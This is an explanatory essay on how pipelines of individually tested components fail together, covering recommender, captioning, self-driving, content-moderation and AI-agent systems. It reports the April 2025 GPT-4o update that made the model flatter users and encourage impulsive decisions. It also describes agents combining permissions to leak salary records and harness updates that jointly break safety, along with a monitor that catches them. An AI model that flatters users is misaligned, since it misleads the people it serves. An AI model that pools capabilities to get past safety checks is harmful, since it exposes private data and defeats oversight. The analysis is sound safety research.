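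Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, report that independent agents amplify errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for agents under a central coordinator. These are trace-level factors, which are estimates, based on the records of each run, of how much extra work coordination failures caused. They don't measure how many more answers were wrong. Kim and colleagues put a separate task-level factor, the group's failure rate divided by that of a single agent, at about 1.1 to 1.3. The last column below shows this task-level factor, calculated from their average success rates across six sets of tasks.

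| Arrangement | Trace-level factor | Failure rate relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Independent agents | 17.2 | 1.18 |
| Agents that debate as equals | 7.8 | 0.98 |
| Central coordinator | 4.4 | 1.01 |
| Coordinator plus direct messages | 5.1 | 1.03 |

The 17.2 figure also cannot measure agents repeating one another's errors, because the independent agents never exchanged messages. A final step joined their answers without comparing them. After Kim and colleagues accounted for other features of the groups, the trace-level factor had no significant overall effect on success (p = 0.658).

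Their data on factual errors are more informative about the effects of communication. Groups that checked their work, through either a coordinator or debate, made on average 22.7% fewer factual errors than a single agent, while independent agents made 4.6% more. Messages between agents can therefore raise both sides of the growth condition, by giving a false claim more chances to spread and other agents more chances to correct it.

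A coordinator can contain an error or spread it, depending on where the error starts. In the LangGraph framework, Xie and colleagues found that a false claim planted in one worker reached only 9.7% of agents, because it had to pass through the coordinator first. When they planted the claim in the coordinator, it reached every agent.

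## Why components that pass their own tests can fail together

Improving a pipeline's components one at a time and retesting each one often reduces its errors. But improving one component can make the whole product worse, and combining changes that are each safe alone can be unsafe.

### Better parts, worse captions

*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2017), an early study of this problem, examined a system that writes captions for photographs. A visual detector lists words that seem to fit the image. A language model without access to the image turns the list into 500 likely sentences. A reranker picks the sentence that best matches the image.

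For a photograph of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector wrongly listed "computer" among the objects. Correcting the list made the caption worse because the language model treated a teddy bear in glasses as unlikely and wrote about a person instead.

The researchers measured such effects by paying people to correct one component's output by hand and then running the rest of the system on the corrected version. Other people judged the resulting captions for 1,000 images.

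| What people corrected | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.8% |
| Detector, activities only | 57.1% |
| Detector, objects only | 69.1% |
| Detector, objects and activities | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three components | 86.9% |

Correcting the activities (the verbs in the list) slightly lowered the share of satisfactory captions, whether or not people also corrected the objects. The drops were only seven and eleven captions in a thousand and could be chance, but a more accurate list should have improved the captions, and it didn't. The detector's verbs were already fairly accurate, and the language model could not always build a sensible sentence from the right ones, producing, for example, "A woman holding an office".

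Across the whole system, the components interfered with each other less than the teddy bear example suggests. The gains from correcting the three components separately add up to 27.5 percentage points, close to the 29.1 points from correcting them all together. The study's more practical finding was that the reranker was the best component to improve, although the designers had expected it to be the detector.

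### Self-defeating improvements

If a later component has adapted to an earlier one's mistakes, retraining it might seem to be enough. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, showed that it sometimes isn't. They define a self-defeating improvement as a change that makes one model better on its own test but makes a model downstream of it worse, even after the downstream model has been through retraining. To explain how this can happen, they split the downstream model's avoidable error into three parts:

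downstream error = upstream error + approximation error + estimation error

In their illustrations, an upstream model places each item at a point on a plane, and a downstream model then draws a boundary between two classes of points, red and green.

Upstream error is the error that remains even with the best possible downstream model, because the upstream output lacks some information. Suppose the upstream model gets better at separating cats from dogs by placing all dogs at nearly the same point. A downstream model that has to tell dog breeds apart now performs worse, and retraining it can't recover the lost information.

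Approximation error arises when the downstream model is too simple. In the example, it can draw only straight lines. The old upstream model put the points in the wrong places, but a straight line happened to separate red from green. The improved model puts the points closer to their true positions, where the boundary is curved, so any straight line misclassifies more of them.

Estimation error comes from having too little training data. Here the downstream model can draw curves, but it has only six labeled points to learn from, which are too few to find the more complicated curve that the more accurate positions require.

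When two upstream models feed the same downstream one, they can introduce another kind of error, which Wu and colleagues call upstream compatibility error. Suppose that 50 of 100 points are green and the rest are red. Model A recognizes 20 of the green points, model B recognizes the other 30, and neither mistakes a red point for a green one. A downstream model that calls a point green if either of them does is always right. If a new model replaces A and recognizes 30 green points, but the same 30 as B, the system misses the other 20, even though the new model is more accurate than A. A platform with two moderation filters could lose recall in the same way by upgrading one of them.

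Wu and colleagues also found self-defeating improvements in a realistic system for self-driving cars. It compares the images from two cameras to estimate how far away everything is, and separate models use the result to detect cars and pedestrians. The first step measures disparity, the number of pixels by which an object's position differs between the two images. Nearby objects have a large disparity and distant ones a small one:

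distance = constant / disparity

With a constant of 400, a disparity of 40 pixels means the object is 10 meters away, and an error of one pixel changes the estimate by about 0.3 meters. A disparity of 8 pixels means 50 meters, and the same error can change the estimate by 7 meters.

The original model had learned to minimize errors in distance, so it concentrated on faraway objects. The new one learned to minimize errors in disparity, which the component's test also measured. Its average error was 1.21 pixels, compared with 1.28 for the original. But it was less accurate at long range, where most of the cars were. The car detection score fell from 39.9 to 38.8 with one detector and from 33.6 to 32.8 with another, on a scale where 100 is perfect.

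Pedestrian detection suffered for a different reason. The test counted only pedestrians within 20 meters, where the new disparity model was better, yet the first detector's score dropped from 34.4 to 27.6 and the second's barely changed. Both detectors had trained on pedestrians at all distances, and the distant ones now looked noisier, which probably made it harder to learn what a pedestrian looks like. When the researchers removed distant pedestrians from the training data, the new disparity model raised both scores, to 34.2 and 46.1, but the first detector's score was still only about what it had been before the upgrade.

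### Candidate finders that hide the best item from the ranker

Large recommendation systems such as X's feed first reduce a huge collection of items to a short list and then rank the list. Hron, Krauth and colleagues (2021), in *On component interactions in two-stage recommender systems*, studied systems in which several simple models find the candidates and a more accurate one ranks them. They separated the loss in quality due to finding candidates from the loss due to ranking. If the best item is worth 1.0 to the user, the best candidate 0.7 and the item shown 0.6, then finding candidates accounts for 0.3 of the loss and ranking for 0.1.

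A good ranker can be trained without considering the finders, because its task is the same whichever candidates it receives. The finders are harder to train separately. Hron and colleagues prove this with small examples. One has three items, worth 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. Finder A is responsible for the first item and finder B for the other two, and each nominates one item. Finder B is a simple model that cannot use all the information about the items. In the information it can use, the first item is the exact opposite of the third, so if it predicts a value of *w* for the third, it has to predict −*w* for the first.

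If finder B trains on all three items, its best compromise is

w = (1.0 − 0.25) / 2 = 0.375

The nominator can correctly predict the second item's value of 0.5, so it nominates that item, and the ranker never receives the best one. Even a perfect ranker can then show nothing worth more than 0.5, while a random choice among the three items would average 0.58. More data would not help, because 0.375 is already the best fit.

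Training finder B only on its own two items solves the problem here, because B no longer has to fit the first item. But Hron and colleagues construct a four-item case where this fails and training on all the items works, so neither rule is reliable in general.

Changing which items each finder handles can help. If finder A had the third item and finder B the first two, the best item would always reach the ranker. Choosing such pools by hand is difficult in a real system, so the researchers trained the finders together with a component that learns which finder should specialize in which items. On Amazon product data with 100 categories, the learned pools usually gave better recommendations than random ones. The main exceptions were cases with little training data or with models large enough to overfit.

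Interactions between components can also help a system. In the experiments, two-stage systems did much better than any of their finders alone, because the ranker could correct many of the finders' mistakes. If one item in ten is good, ten finders that each pick one at random will nominate at least one good item 65% of the time. The proofs rely on examples chosen to produce failures, and Hron and colleagues had no access to a commercial system where they could look for similar failures.

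### Two safe agents, one unsafe combination

Similarly, components that are safe on their own can be unsafe together. Suppose a company has one AI agent that can read salary records but cannot send anything outside the company, and another that can email anyone but cannot read the records. Neither agent can leak the salaries alone, but they can if they work together.

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, turns this idea into a theorem. Write cl(S) for everything that a set of capabilities S makes possible. To compute it, start with S and keep adding any capability whose prerequisites are all present. Let r be reading the records, e be sending email outside and f be the forbidden leak, which requires both r and e. Then

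cl({r}) = {r}

cl({e}) = {e}

cl({r, e}) = {r, e, f}

The first two sets are safe, but their union is not. The failure depends on f having two prerequisites. If every capability had only one prerequisite, anything the agents could do together would trace back to a single starting capability, and an agent with that capability could have done it alone.

The theorem disproves the common assumption that agents must be safe together if each has passed a safety check on its own. Spera acknowledges that the underlying mathematics is old and that security researchers have for decades studied attacks that combine harmless-looking permissions.

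The theorem does not imply that most combinations are dangerous, or that agents will do everything they can. Spera found joint prerequisites in 42.6% of 900 recorded sequences of tool use, but a joint prerequisite is usually harmless. In the paper's example of a travel agent, booking a flight requires both a price and a visa check. The 42.6% figure is also uncertain because an automated rule identified the joint prerequisites in one of the two datasets.

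The theorem still allows combinations to be checked. Given a complete list of capabilities and their prerequisites, a computer can quickly work out everything that a group of agents could reach. Completing the list is difficult because someone has to think of possibilities such as an agent without email leaking a salary through a calendar invitation.

Spera goes too far in claiming that better component design cannot fix the problem. If the company forbids every agent from sending anything outside, no combination of agents can leak the records by email. A strict enough rule for each component therefore guarantees that the whole system is safe. But the same rule also blocks agents that write to customers and never access salary records.

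Checking whole agents also has limits. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, consider an agent that runs some program and, if that program finishes, runs a dangerous one. Predicting whether this agent is safe means predicting whether the first program will finish, and no algorithm can do that for every program. If the agent has limited time and memory, the question can be answered in principle, but the computation can take impractically long. These results apply to methods that must work for every agent, so it may still be possible to prove that one particular agent is safe, especially if it has only a few simple tools.

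### Agent updates that are safe alone and in pairs

An AI agent consists of a language model and a harness, the software that supplies the model's memory, instructions and tools. Some harnesses now update themselves from experience. In *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether updates that are safe separately can be unsafe together.

Their introductory example has the same structure as the salary leak. One update adds Bob to a group that may use any bank account the agent has on file, and another adds a new account to the agent's memory. Bob can use the new account only if both updates are made.

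In the experiments, existing self-improvement methods generated updates to the memory, instructions and tools of an agent based on the language model Qwen3-32B. The researchers ran each task without updates, with each update alone and with both. They counted a pair as eligible only if the agent remained safe and useful without updates and with each update alone. For trios, they also required every pair within the trio to be safe and useful.

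| Benchmark | Eligible pairs | Pairs that failed | Eligible trios | Trios that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (banking tasks) | 157 | 22 (14.0%) | 138 | 15 (10.9%) |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 11 | 2 (18.2%) | Too few to test | – |
| Agent Security Bench | 1,243 | 19 (1.5%) | 578 | 3 (0.5%) |

In total, 43 pairs and 18 trios failed, although nobody had designed the updates to cause harm. The researchers also examined the agent's actions in each failure to confirm that the violation depended on the combination.

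Zhang and colleagues point out that the failure rates are not estimates of how often this happens in practice. The 60 AgentDojo tasks were all versions of one request, to calculate a refund. Every pair there included the same tool update, and every trio included the same tool and memory updates, so the 22 and 15 failures may come from only a few underlying problems. Agent Security Bench is more varied, covering ten occupations, but the researchers deliberately chose new tools that could have serious consequences, such as one that shuts systems down.

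The trios matter because they show that testing every pair is not enough, and the number of combinations grows quickly. With n versions each of the memory, instructions and tools, there are

3n² + n³

combinations of two or three. That is 1,300 when n is 10 and about a million when n is 100.

Testing the updated harness as a whole avoids the need to test every combination of updates separately, but any one test exercises only some of those combinations. One such method missed 6 of the 22 failures caused by pairs of updates on AgentDojo. Zhang and colleagues instead built a monitor that tracks which updates might interact and checks a combination when the agent is about to act on it. The monitor missed 2 of the 22 failures and had to check only about a third of the agent's actions.

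### The GPT-4o sycophancy update

In April 2025 OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered people, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to the fullest account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing the update on April 25, changed the model's instructions two days later to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version on April 28.

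OpenAI usually tests many small changes separately and then combines them into one model. This update changed how the model used people's feedback, its memory of earlier conversations and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have weakened the main reward signal used in training, which had been limiting sycophancy. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

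Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 1 point more than a flattering one, and three changes each shift the balance by 0.4 points toward flattery. The honest answer still leads by 0.6 points with one change and by 0.2 with two, so each change and each pair would pass a test for sycophancy. With all three, the flattering answer leads by 0.2 points, so training makes the model more flattering.

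This may not be what happened. OpenAI wrote only that the changes "may have played a part", and it did not report retraining the model with one change left out at a time. The thumbs-up reward alone could have caused most of the damage.

OpenAI also tested the combined model before releasing it, but none of its release tests measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new model. However, OpenAI's measures in such trials include the same thumbs-up ratings that the update had added to training, so the trial shared a bias with the reward and was unlikely to expose it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, which it later called the wrong decision, and promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems with a model's behavior block a release.

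A product can fail after passing its tests because of a fault in a single change, rather than an interaction between changes. In spring 2026, three separate faults lowered the quality of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. InfoQ (2026) reported that internal testing missed all three, partly because staff used different versions from the public and partly because the tests were too narrow to detect a 3% drop in quality. According to Anthropic, one faulty change passed code reviews, unit tests and end-to-end tests because the fault appeared only in stale sessions. Better tests of each change could have caught these problems without testing the changes in combination.

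### Guarantees that do combine

Software engineers can sometimes prove that a whole program is safe by proving things about its parts. They give each part a contract that states what it requires from the other parts and what it must do when those requirements are met.

*End-to-end Compositional Verification of Program Safety through Verified and Verifying Compilation* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates the method on a hash map, which stores items in numbered buckets. One module, written in C, manages an array of ten buckets. To find an item's bucket, it calls a function in a second module, written in a Rust-like language. The function divides the item's key by the number of buckets and returns the remainder.

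The function would fail if the number of buckets were zero, and the C module would read the wrong part of memory if the function returned too large a number. The function's contract therefore requires a nonzero number of buckets and guarantees a result smaller than that number. The C module always supplies ten, so it meets the requirement, and the guarantee keeps it from reading past its tenth bucket. The researchers could prove each module safe separately, using only the other's contract, and then combine the proofs into one for the finished program.

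This is consistent with Spera's theorem. The check on the salary agent covered only what the agent could do alone. A contract would also cover what it may give to others, for instance by forbidding it to pass salary records to any agent that can email outside addresses. If every agent followed such a contract, no combination of agents could send the records outside by that route.

Learned components make contracts much harder to write. Wu and colleagues, who named self-defeating improvements, observe that machine-learning models rarely behave like proper software modules because nobody has specified exactly what they should do. A requirement like "do not flatter the user" is far less precise than "return a number smaller than ten." They suggest restricting the form of a model's output, for example by calibrating its scores so that 0.8 always means an 80% probability. This would help a downstream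 component that relies on what a score means. It probably would not have helped the car detector, which got worse because the new disparity model made its errors in a different place.

A contract also has to hold for the inputs that other components send, and a good average on a test set does not establish that. For example, a filter's average recall does not guarantee the same recall on the posts a ranker will favor.

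Some weaker guarantees still hold after the ranker selects posts. If the ranker always shows at least 1% of the posts it receives, it can raise the harmful share at most 100-fold. So if at most 0.03% of the posts that pass the filter are harmful, at most 3% of the feed will be. But the 0.03% limit has to hold for current posts, not just for last year's test data.

Probabilities of failure can be combined in a similar way. If each of four components breaks its contract at most 1% of the time, the pipeline will have a broken contract at most 4% of the time, even if the components tend to fail on the same cases. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, a 2026 position paper, argues for probabilistic contracts in agents based on language models. But the 1% limit has to hold for the inputs each component receives inside the pipeline. If an upstream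 model changes, or an optimizer starts to favor unusual cases, someone has to measure the failure rates again.

Another option is to put the guarantee in ordinary software around the learned component. A program that blocks any payment above a budget can enforce that limit on every agent it controls, however the agent behaves. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) develops this approach for agents' tools. Each software module comes with its own guarantees, which combine when a developer builds a tool from several modules. The proof still applies only to a model of the system. For example, the software may record a payment as within budget while the service that receives it charges an extra fee.

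## Measuring a pipeline as a whole

Testing components separately cannot show what a pipeline delivers, so someone has to measure the output of the whole pipeline. On social media, the most common such measure is the share of views that go to rule-breaking content.

### Prevalence and violative view rate

Meta calls this measure prevalence:

prevalence = views of violating content / all views

If people view posts 10 million times in a day and 12,000 of those views are of posts that break the rules, prevalence is 0.12%. The figure is the same whether one post received all 12,000 views or 12,000 posts received one each. Prevalence therefore depends on both the filter, which determines how many bad posts remain, and the ranker, which determines how many views they get. It also includes the views a post receives before it is removed. Facebook (2019) compared prevalence to air-quality monitoring,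 which measures the concentration of a pollutant in the air people breathe.

Figures for the filter alone leave out what it missed. Of the scam ads Meta removed, it found 92% before anyone reported them, but this figure excludes the scam ads it never removed. Facebook (2021) acknowledged this limit of its similar figure for hate speech, which was over 97%. Meta's *Precision* (2025) defines another such figure, the percentage of content Meta acted on that broke the rules.

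Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put precision at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram in mid-2026. It also reported two notable changes in prevalence.

| Category | Late 2025 | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Violent and graphic content, Facebook | 0.15–0.16% | 0.20–0.21% |
| Violent and graphic content, Instagram | 0.09–0.10% | 0.14–0.15% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity, Facebook | 0.10–0.11% | 0.07–0.08% |

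Meta attributed the increases to world events and the decrease to language models that closed gaps in enforcement. A prevalence of 0.20% means one in every 500 views.

YouTube's version is the violative view rate, which Google's *Transparency Report* defines as the estimated proportion of views that are of videos violating YouTube's guidelines, excluding spam. The first rate YouTube (2021) published, for the last quarter of 2020, was 0.16% to 0.18%, more than 70% lower than three years earlier. YouTube's rate covers all the guidelines together, whereas Meta reports each category separately, so the companies' figures are not comparable.

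A rate can also change even if people keep watching the same videos. YouTube's rate rose slightly when it tightened its gambling rules in early 2025, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*.

### How platforms sample and label views

To estimate prevalence, a platform draws a random sample of views rather than posts, so a post with a million views is a million times as likely to appear as a post with one. Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls over the Calculation and Reporting* (2022) describes the procedure at the end of 2021. At least two people reviewed every sampled item, and a third decided when they disagreed. The samples came from parts of Facebook and Instagram that accounted for more than 90% of views. The accounting firm Ernst & Young examined the controls and calculations but gave no opinion on whether reviewers had labeled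 content correctly.

Violations are so rare that a simple random sample has to be very large. If the true prevalence is 0.1%, a sample of 10,000 views will contain about ten violations, and the estimate could easily fall between 0.04% and 0.16%.

Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, reduces this problem by deliberately oversampling suspicious items, as Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, explain. An item's chance of selection is roughly proportional to its views multiplied by a risk score from the platform's safety models. The estimate then gives less weight to the items with high risk scores. Suppose a sample contains 900 items with a score of 0.1 and 100 with a score of 0.8, and that 40 of the high-scoring items break the rules. That is 4% of the sample, but dividing each item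 by its score gives

(40 / 0.8) / (900 / 0.1 + 100 / 0.8) = 50 / 9,125 ≈ 0.55%

This method raised the share of violations in Pinterest's samples by a factor of 6 to 11. But one violating item with a score of 0.1 would count as much as eight with a score of 0.8. Violations that the safety models miss rarely appear in the sample, and each one that does changes the estimate a lot.

A language model labels Pinterest's samples, and people check some of its decisions. Depending on the policy, the company labels 10,000 to 100,000 items a day, enough to detect changes of about 5% to 6.5% in the weekly average.

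Even a very accurate labeler can distort a small percentage. Suppose true prevalence is 0.1%, and the labeler recognizes 90% of violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else. Then

measured prevalence = 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1% × 99.9% ≈ 0.19%

which is nearly double the true figure. If the platform knows both error rates from a carefully checked sample, it can reverse the calculation:

true prevalence = (0.19% − 0.1%) / (0.9 − 0.001) ≈ 0.1%

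Dobi and colleagues use this correction only when false alarms make up a significant part of the measured figure. They found that most of the false alarms were borderline items rather than plainly harmless ones.

### What an average over views leaves out

Prevalence does not show how unevenly harm is spread across people. Suppose 1,000 people each see 100 posts, and 100 of the 100,000 views are of violating posts. Prevalence is 0.1% whether 100 people see one such post each or one person sees all 100.

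Dobi and colleagues suggest a second measure, user reach, which is the share of users who see at least one violating item in a day. In this example, reach is 10% in the first case and 0.1% in the second, so the result looks much better when one person receives all the harm. A platform would also need to report how many violating items the most exposed users see. This matters for systems like Meta's advertising, which tended to show more scam ads to people who had already clicked on one.

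Harm can also fall mainly on the targets of abuse rather than its viewers. Meta relaxed its moderation in early 2025. In the first quarter of that year, the prevalence of bullying and harassment on Facebook rose only from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08% (The Hans India, *Meta’s Policy Shift Sparks Surge in Harmful Content Across Facebook*). The Center for Countering Digital Hate, an advocacy group, studied nearly eight million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of Congress in the six months before and after the change (The Star, *Watchdog*, 2026). It counted 15,700 bullying or harassing comments before the change and 39,900 after (Ynetnews, *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*).

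The two sets of figures cover different periods, and one counts views while the other counts comments. But both could be accurate, because even a large rise in abuse of 100 people has little effect on an average over everything people view on Facebook.

Prevalence also leaves out any violation that the reviewers labeling the sample fail to recognize. If a convincing false report about a bank fools them as well as the filter and the readers, it counts as a harmless post, however many people see it.

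Meta's figures suggest that its reviewers have missed a substantial share of some violations. In late 2025, the measured prevalence of nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, and Meta attributed the apparent increase to changes in how it trained reviewers and organized their work. If the new labels are correct and people's actual exposure stayed the same, the old labels missed about a third of the violating views. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) described a similar apparent rise and stated that actual views of violating content had not increased. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) attributed increases in several categories mainly to changes in review.

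In March 2026, Meta announced that it would start using AI to help measure prevalence, with the effects to appear in its next reports. Part of the reported fall in nudity on Facebook between late 2025 and mid-2026 could come from this change in labeling. An automated labeler that resembles the filter may also miss the same posts, making prevalence look lower than it is. Pinterest keeps its labeler separate from its enforcement models, which reduces this risk but does not remove it, since different models often make the same mistakes.

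The prevalence measure excludes some violations by definition. According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report*, the prevalence of bullying includes only cases that reviewers can recognize without a deeper understanding of the context, so it leaves out an insult that only the victim's classmates would understand.

### Why every component check can pass

Outcome measures are just as important for systems that answer questions. *Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) describes a retrieval system that ran for 11 days before anyone noticed that its answers had become much worse. The system searched a collection of documents and gave the best matches to a language model, which wrote an answer from them. The system's F1 score, a measure of accuracy and completeness on which 1 is perfect, had fallen from 0.82 to 0.59.

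Throughout the fault, every component passed its checks, which covered response times, error rates and whether the component was running. A rebuild of the search index had caused the fault by changing the scaling of the lists of numbers that represent documents. As a result, 40% of the documents the search returned were irrelevant, and the language model wrote fluent but wrong answers from them.

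Many search systems compare a question with a document by multiplying the matching numbers in their lists and adding up the results. This measures similarity of meaning only if all the lists have the same magnitude. Suppose a relevant document scores 0.9 and an irrelevant one 0.5. If a rebuild doubles every number in the irrelevant document's list, its score becomes 1.0 and it ranks first. The search component still returns results on time and without an error.

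More thorough component tests could also have missed the fault. The language model would have given good answers in a test with hand-picked documents, and the search software would have returned good matches in a test on an old copy of the index. But if the team had run 200 questions with known answers through the whole system every day, a drop of 23 points would have been obvious on the first day. With about 82% of answers correct, chance alone would typically move the result by about 3 points.

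Paul and Nandy describe a similar incident at an organization they do not name, so nobody else can check the details. In their account, a scheduled job began to encode documents with a new model while the system still encoded questions with the old one. The average similarity between questions and the documents returned fell from 0.78 to 0.41. The search still returned the usual number of documents, and nine days passed before a user's complaint led to an investigation.

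### A survey of 150 incidents

Both cases belong to a collection of 150 incidents that Paul and Nandy used to classify failures in compound AI systems. They took 97 from public reports on 12 open-source projects, including LangChain and LlamaIndex, and 53 from anonymized company reports dating from January 2024 to December 2025. Each had a documented cause and had either affected users or alerted an on-call engineer. Two researchers sorted the incidents into 23 types of failure in five groups.

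| Where the failure began | Incidents | Most common type |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 38 | Outdated or mismatched search index |
| Generation | 31 | Invented content after poor search results |
| Tools | 29 | One slow tool that delays everything else |
| Orchestration (coordination of the steps) | 28 | Endless retries or loops |
| Integration | 24 | Mismatched data types between components |

In 51% of the incidents, the system kept producing wrong output that passed every check. Teams took an average of 4.2 days to detect these silent failures, compared with 12 minutes for crashes.

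The percentages describe this collection, not compound AI systems in general, because the open-source incidents come mainly from two projects and the company reports from only a few organizations. The collection could not include silent failures that nobody noticed, so the true share of silent failures and the average time to detect them are probably higher. The researchers also assigned every incident to a boundary between components, so their data cannot support their broader claim that these systems fail at the boundaries rather than within components.

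At least one incident is hard to accept as described. A threshold supposedly changed from 0.85 to 0.85000000000000001 when it was passed from a Python program to a TypeScript one, causing an equality check to fail. But both languages normally store those two numbers identically.

### Experiments that isolate an interaction

A bad result for the whole pipeline does not identify the cause. For example, prevalence can rise because the filter got worse, the ranker changed, or more people posted forbidden material. Exposure-weighted recall isolates the filter's contribution, but it requires an estimate of what the same ranker would show without the filter. Engineers have to change one part of the system and hold the rest constant to get such estimates.

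The simplest change is an ablation, which removes a component. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes one at Facebook, where a random group of users got a ranker with fewer terms for the quality of posts. After a month, these users were viewing about 0.4% more posts than other users. After two years, they were less active than other users, so a short test would have been misleading about the long-term effect.

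An ablation can also remove more than its name suggests. In 2020, Facebook and Instagram gave some users a mostly chronological feed, which dropped both the normal ranker's engagement predictions and its terms that demoted low-quality content. The share of views going to untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram, but because both were removed together, the rise doesn't show that ranking by engagement protects people from such sources. Cunningham and colleagues therefore warn against using such comparisons to infer how engagement and quality are related.

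Substitution, which Nushi and colleagues used on their captioning system, replaces a component's output with a perfect version. If a question-answering system has an F1 score of 0.59, for example, engineers could supply the right documents themselves and measure the score again. If it rises to 0.84, retrieval is the main problem. If it rises only to 0.62, better retrieval would hardly help.

Engineers cannot learn how two components interact by changing only one at a time, so they need to test every combination. The invented figures below give harmful views per 100,000 for a feed with its filter on or off, and with its posts in random order or ranked by predicted engagement.

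| | Random order | Engagement ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Filter off | 300 | 900 |
| Filter on | 30 | 300 |

With random order, the filter reduces harmful views to a tenth. If it did the same with engagement ranking, 90 harmful views would remain. In fact 300 remain, so the interaction accounts for the other 210. The size of the interaction is the ratio of the filter's two effects:

interaction = (300 / 900) / (30 / 300) ≈ 3.3

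A value of 1 would mean that the posts the filter missed were no more appealing than those it caught. Here the value is 3.3 because the filter mostly misses the posts that the ranker favors.

The filter stops 90% of harmful views with random order and 67% with engagement ranking. A team that subtracted instead of dividing would find that it prevents 270 harmful views with random order and 600 with engagement ranking, and could conclude that it works better with the engagement ranker. The second number is larger only because there are more harmful views to prevent.

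A platform could fill in the top row without turning off its filter for real users, which would be irresponsible. It could store the posts that competed for places in the feed, run all four versions on them without showing anyone the results, and label a sample of each version's results. This replay cannot reproduce the replies and shares that would have spread a post further, so it may underestimate the interaction.

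### Planting known errors

In error injection, engineers plant errors upstream and count how many reach the output. Suppose they add 1,000 harmful test posts to a replay, and the filter misses 100 of them. If the ranker selects 1% of ordinary posts but 9% of the missed ones, it amplifies the missed errors by a factor of nine. This result depends on the choice of test posts. If all of them were crude scams that readers ignore, the factor might be close to one even for a ranker that strongly favors convincing rumors. Posts that the filter missed in the past make better test posts.

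Paul and Nandy used error injection to test five kinds of safeguard on a six-component system that included a search component, a language model and a set of tools. They created one fault for each of their 23 types of failure and ran each fault 100 times with and without each safeguard.

| Safeguard | Result |
|---|---|
| Cut off a component that keeps failing | Components affected fell from 3.8 to 0.4 on average |
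| Check the quality of output between components | Caught 73% of silent failures |
| Give each component its own computing resources | Requests affected fell from 78% to 28% |
| Check that output makes sense, not just that its format is valid | Caught 81% of such errors |
| Enforce data types between components | Prevented 92% of integration failures |

These results show that the safeguards can work against known types of fault in one test system, but Paul and Nandy acknowledge that they do not estimate how well the safeguards would work elsewhere. Systems with at least three safeguards recovered in an average of 8.4 minutes, versus 28.7 minutes for those with only basic monitoring. Yet the silent failures in the 150 incidents took an average of 4.2 days just to detect. Either the planted faults were much easier to notice than real ones, or the recovery times left out most of the delay before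 detection.

### Assigning a failure to a component

When a pipeline has many components, testing every combination is impractical, so researchers have tried to infer the source of a failure from records of each run. *SETA* (Chowdhury and D'Souza, 2026) does this without needing the right answers. It alters an input in a way that should not matter much, such as adding artificial fog to a photograph, and checks whether each component's output stays consistent. For example, an object detector may lose some objects in the fog, but it should not report new ones or label the remaining objects differently.

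SETA counts a test as a system failure if any component breaks its consistency rule. It then calculates how often each component broke its rule in the failed tests and divides by the total for all components. If a detector broke its rule in 80 of 100 failed tests and a sign classifier in 40, the shares are

detector: 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4) ≈ 67%

sign classifier: 0.4 / (0.8 + 0.4) ≈ 33%

Chowdhury and D'Souza applied the method to a vision system for railway maintenance vehicles, in which a detector finds objects and sends some of them to specialized classifiers. The detector had the highest score under all ten reported kinds of distortion. With fog, it scored 0.45, compared with 0.30 for the speed-sign classifier and 0.10 for the main-signal classifier. The scores are meant to be shares, but the published values do not add up to one, so their order is more informative than their exact size.

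Chowdhury and D'Souza stress that the scores reflect correlation, not causation. One reason is that SETA can count one component's errors against another. If fog hides a speed sign from the detector, the sign classifier never runs. SETA still adds a failure to the classifier's count, because the classifier ran on the clear photograph but not the foggy one.

SETA also cannot find failures in which every component behaves consistently. If a filter always let the bank rumor through and a ranker always put it first, SETA would record no failure. People can look for such combinations with a structured analysis before deployment.

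Researchers often ask a language model to read the transcript of an AI agent's failed task and name the step that caused the failure. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on transcripts in which people had marked the earliest decisive mistake.

| Transcripts | Best accuracy at naming the step | Best accuracy at naming the agent |
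|---|---|---|
| Short (9 steps on average) | 52% (GPT-5.6 Terra) | 67% (Opus 5) |
| Long (29 steps on average) | 39% (Opus 4.8) | 82% (Opus 5) |

Random guessing would find the right step about 11% of the time in a nine-step transcript and 3% in a 29-step one. The leading models did far better, but several small ones did no better than guessing. An engineer relying on the best model would still look at the wrong step about half the time or more. The differences between the leading models mean little, because the percentages for long transcripts are consistent with a test set of only 28, in which one transcript separates 39% from 36%.

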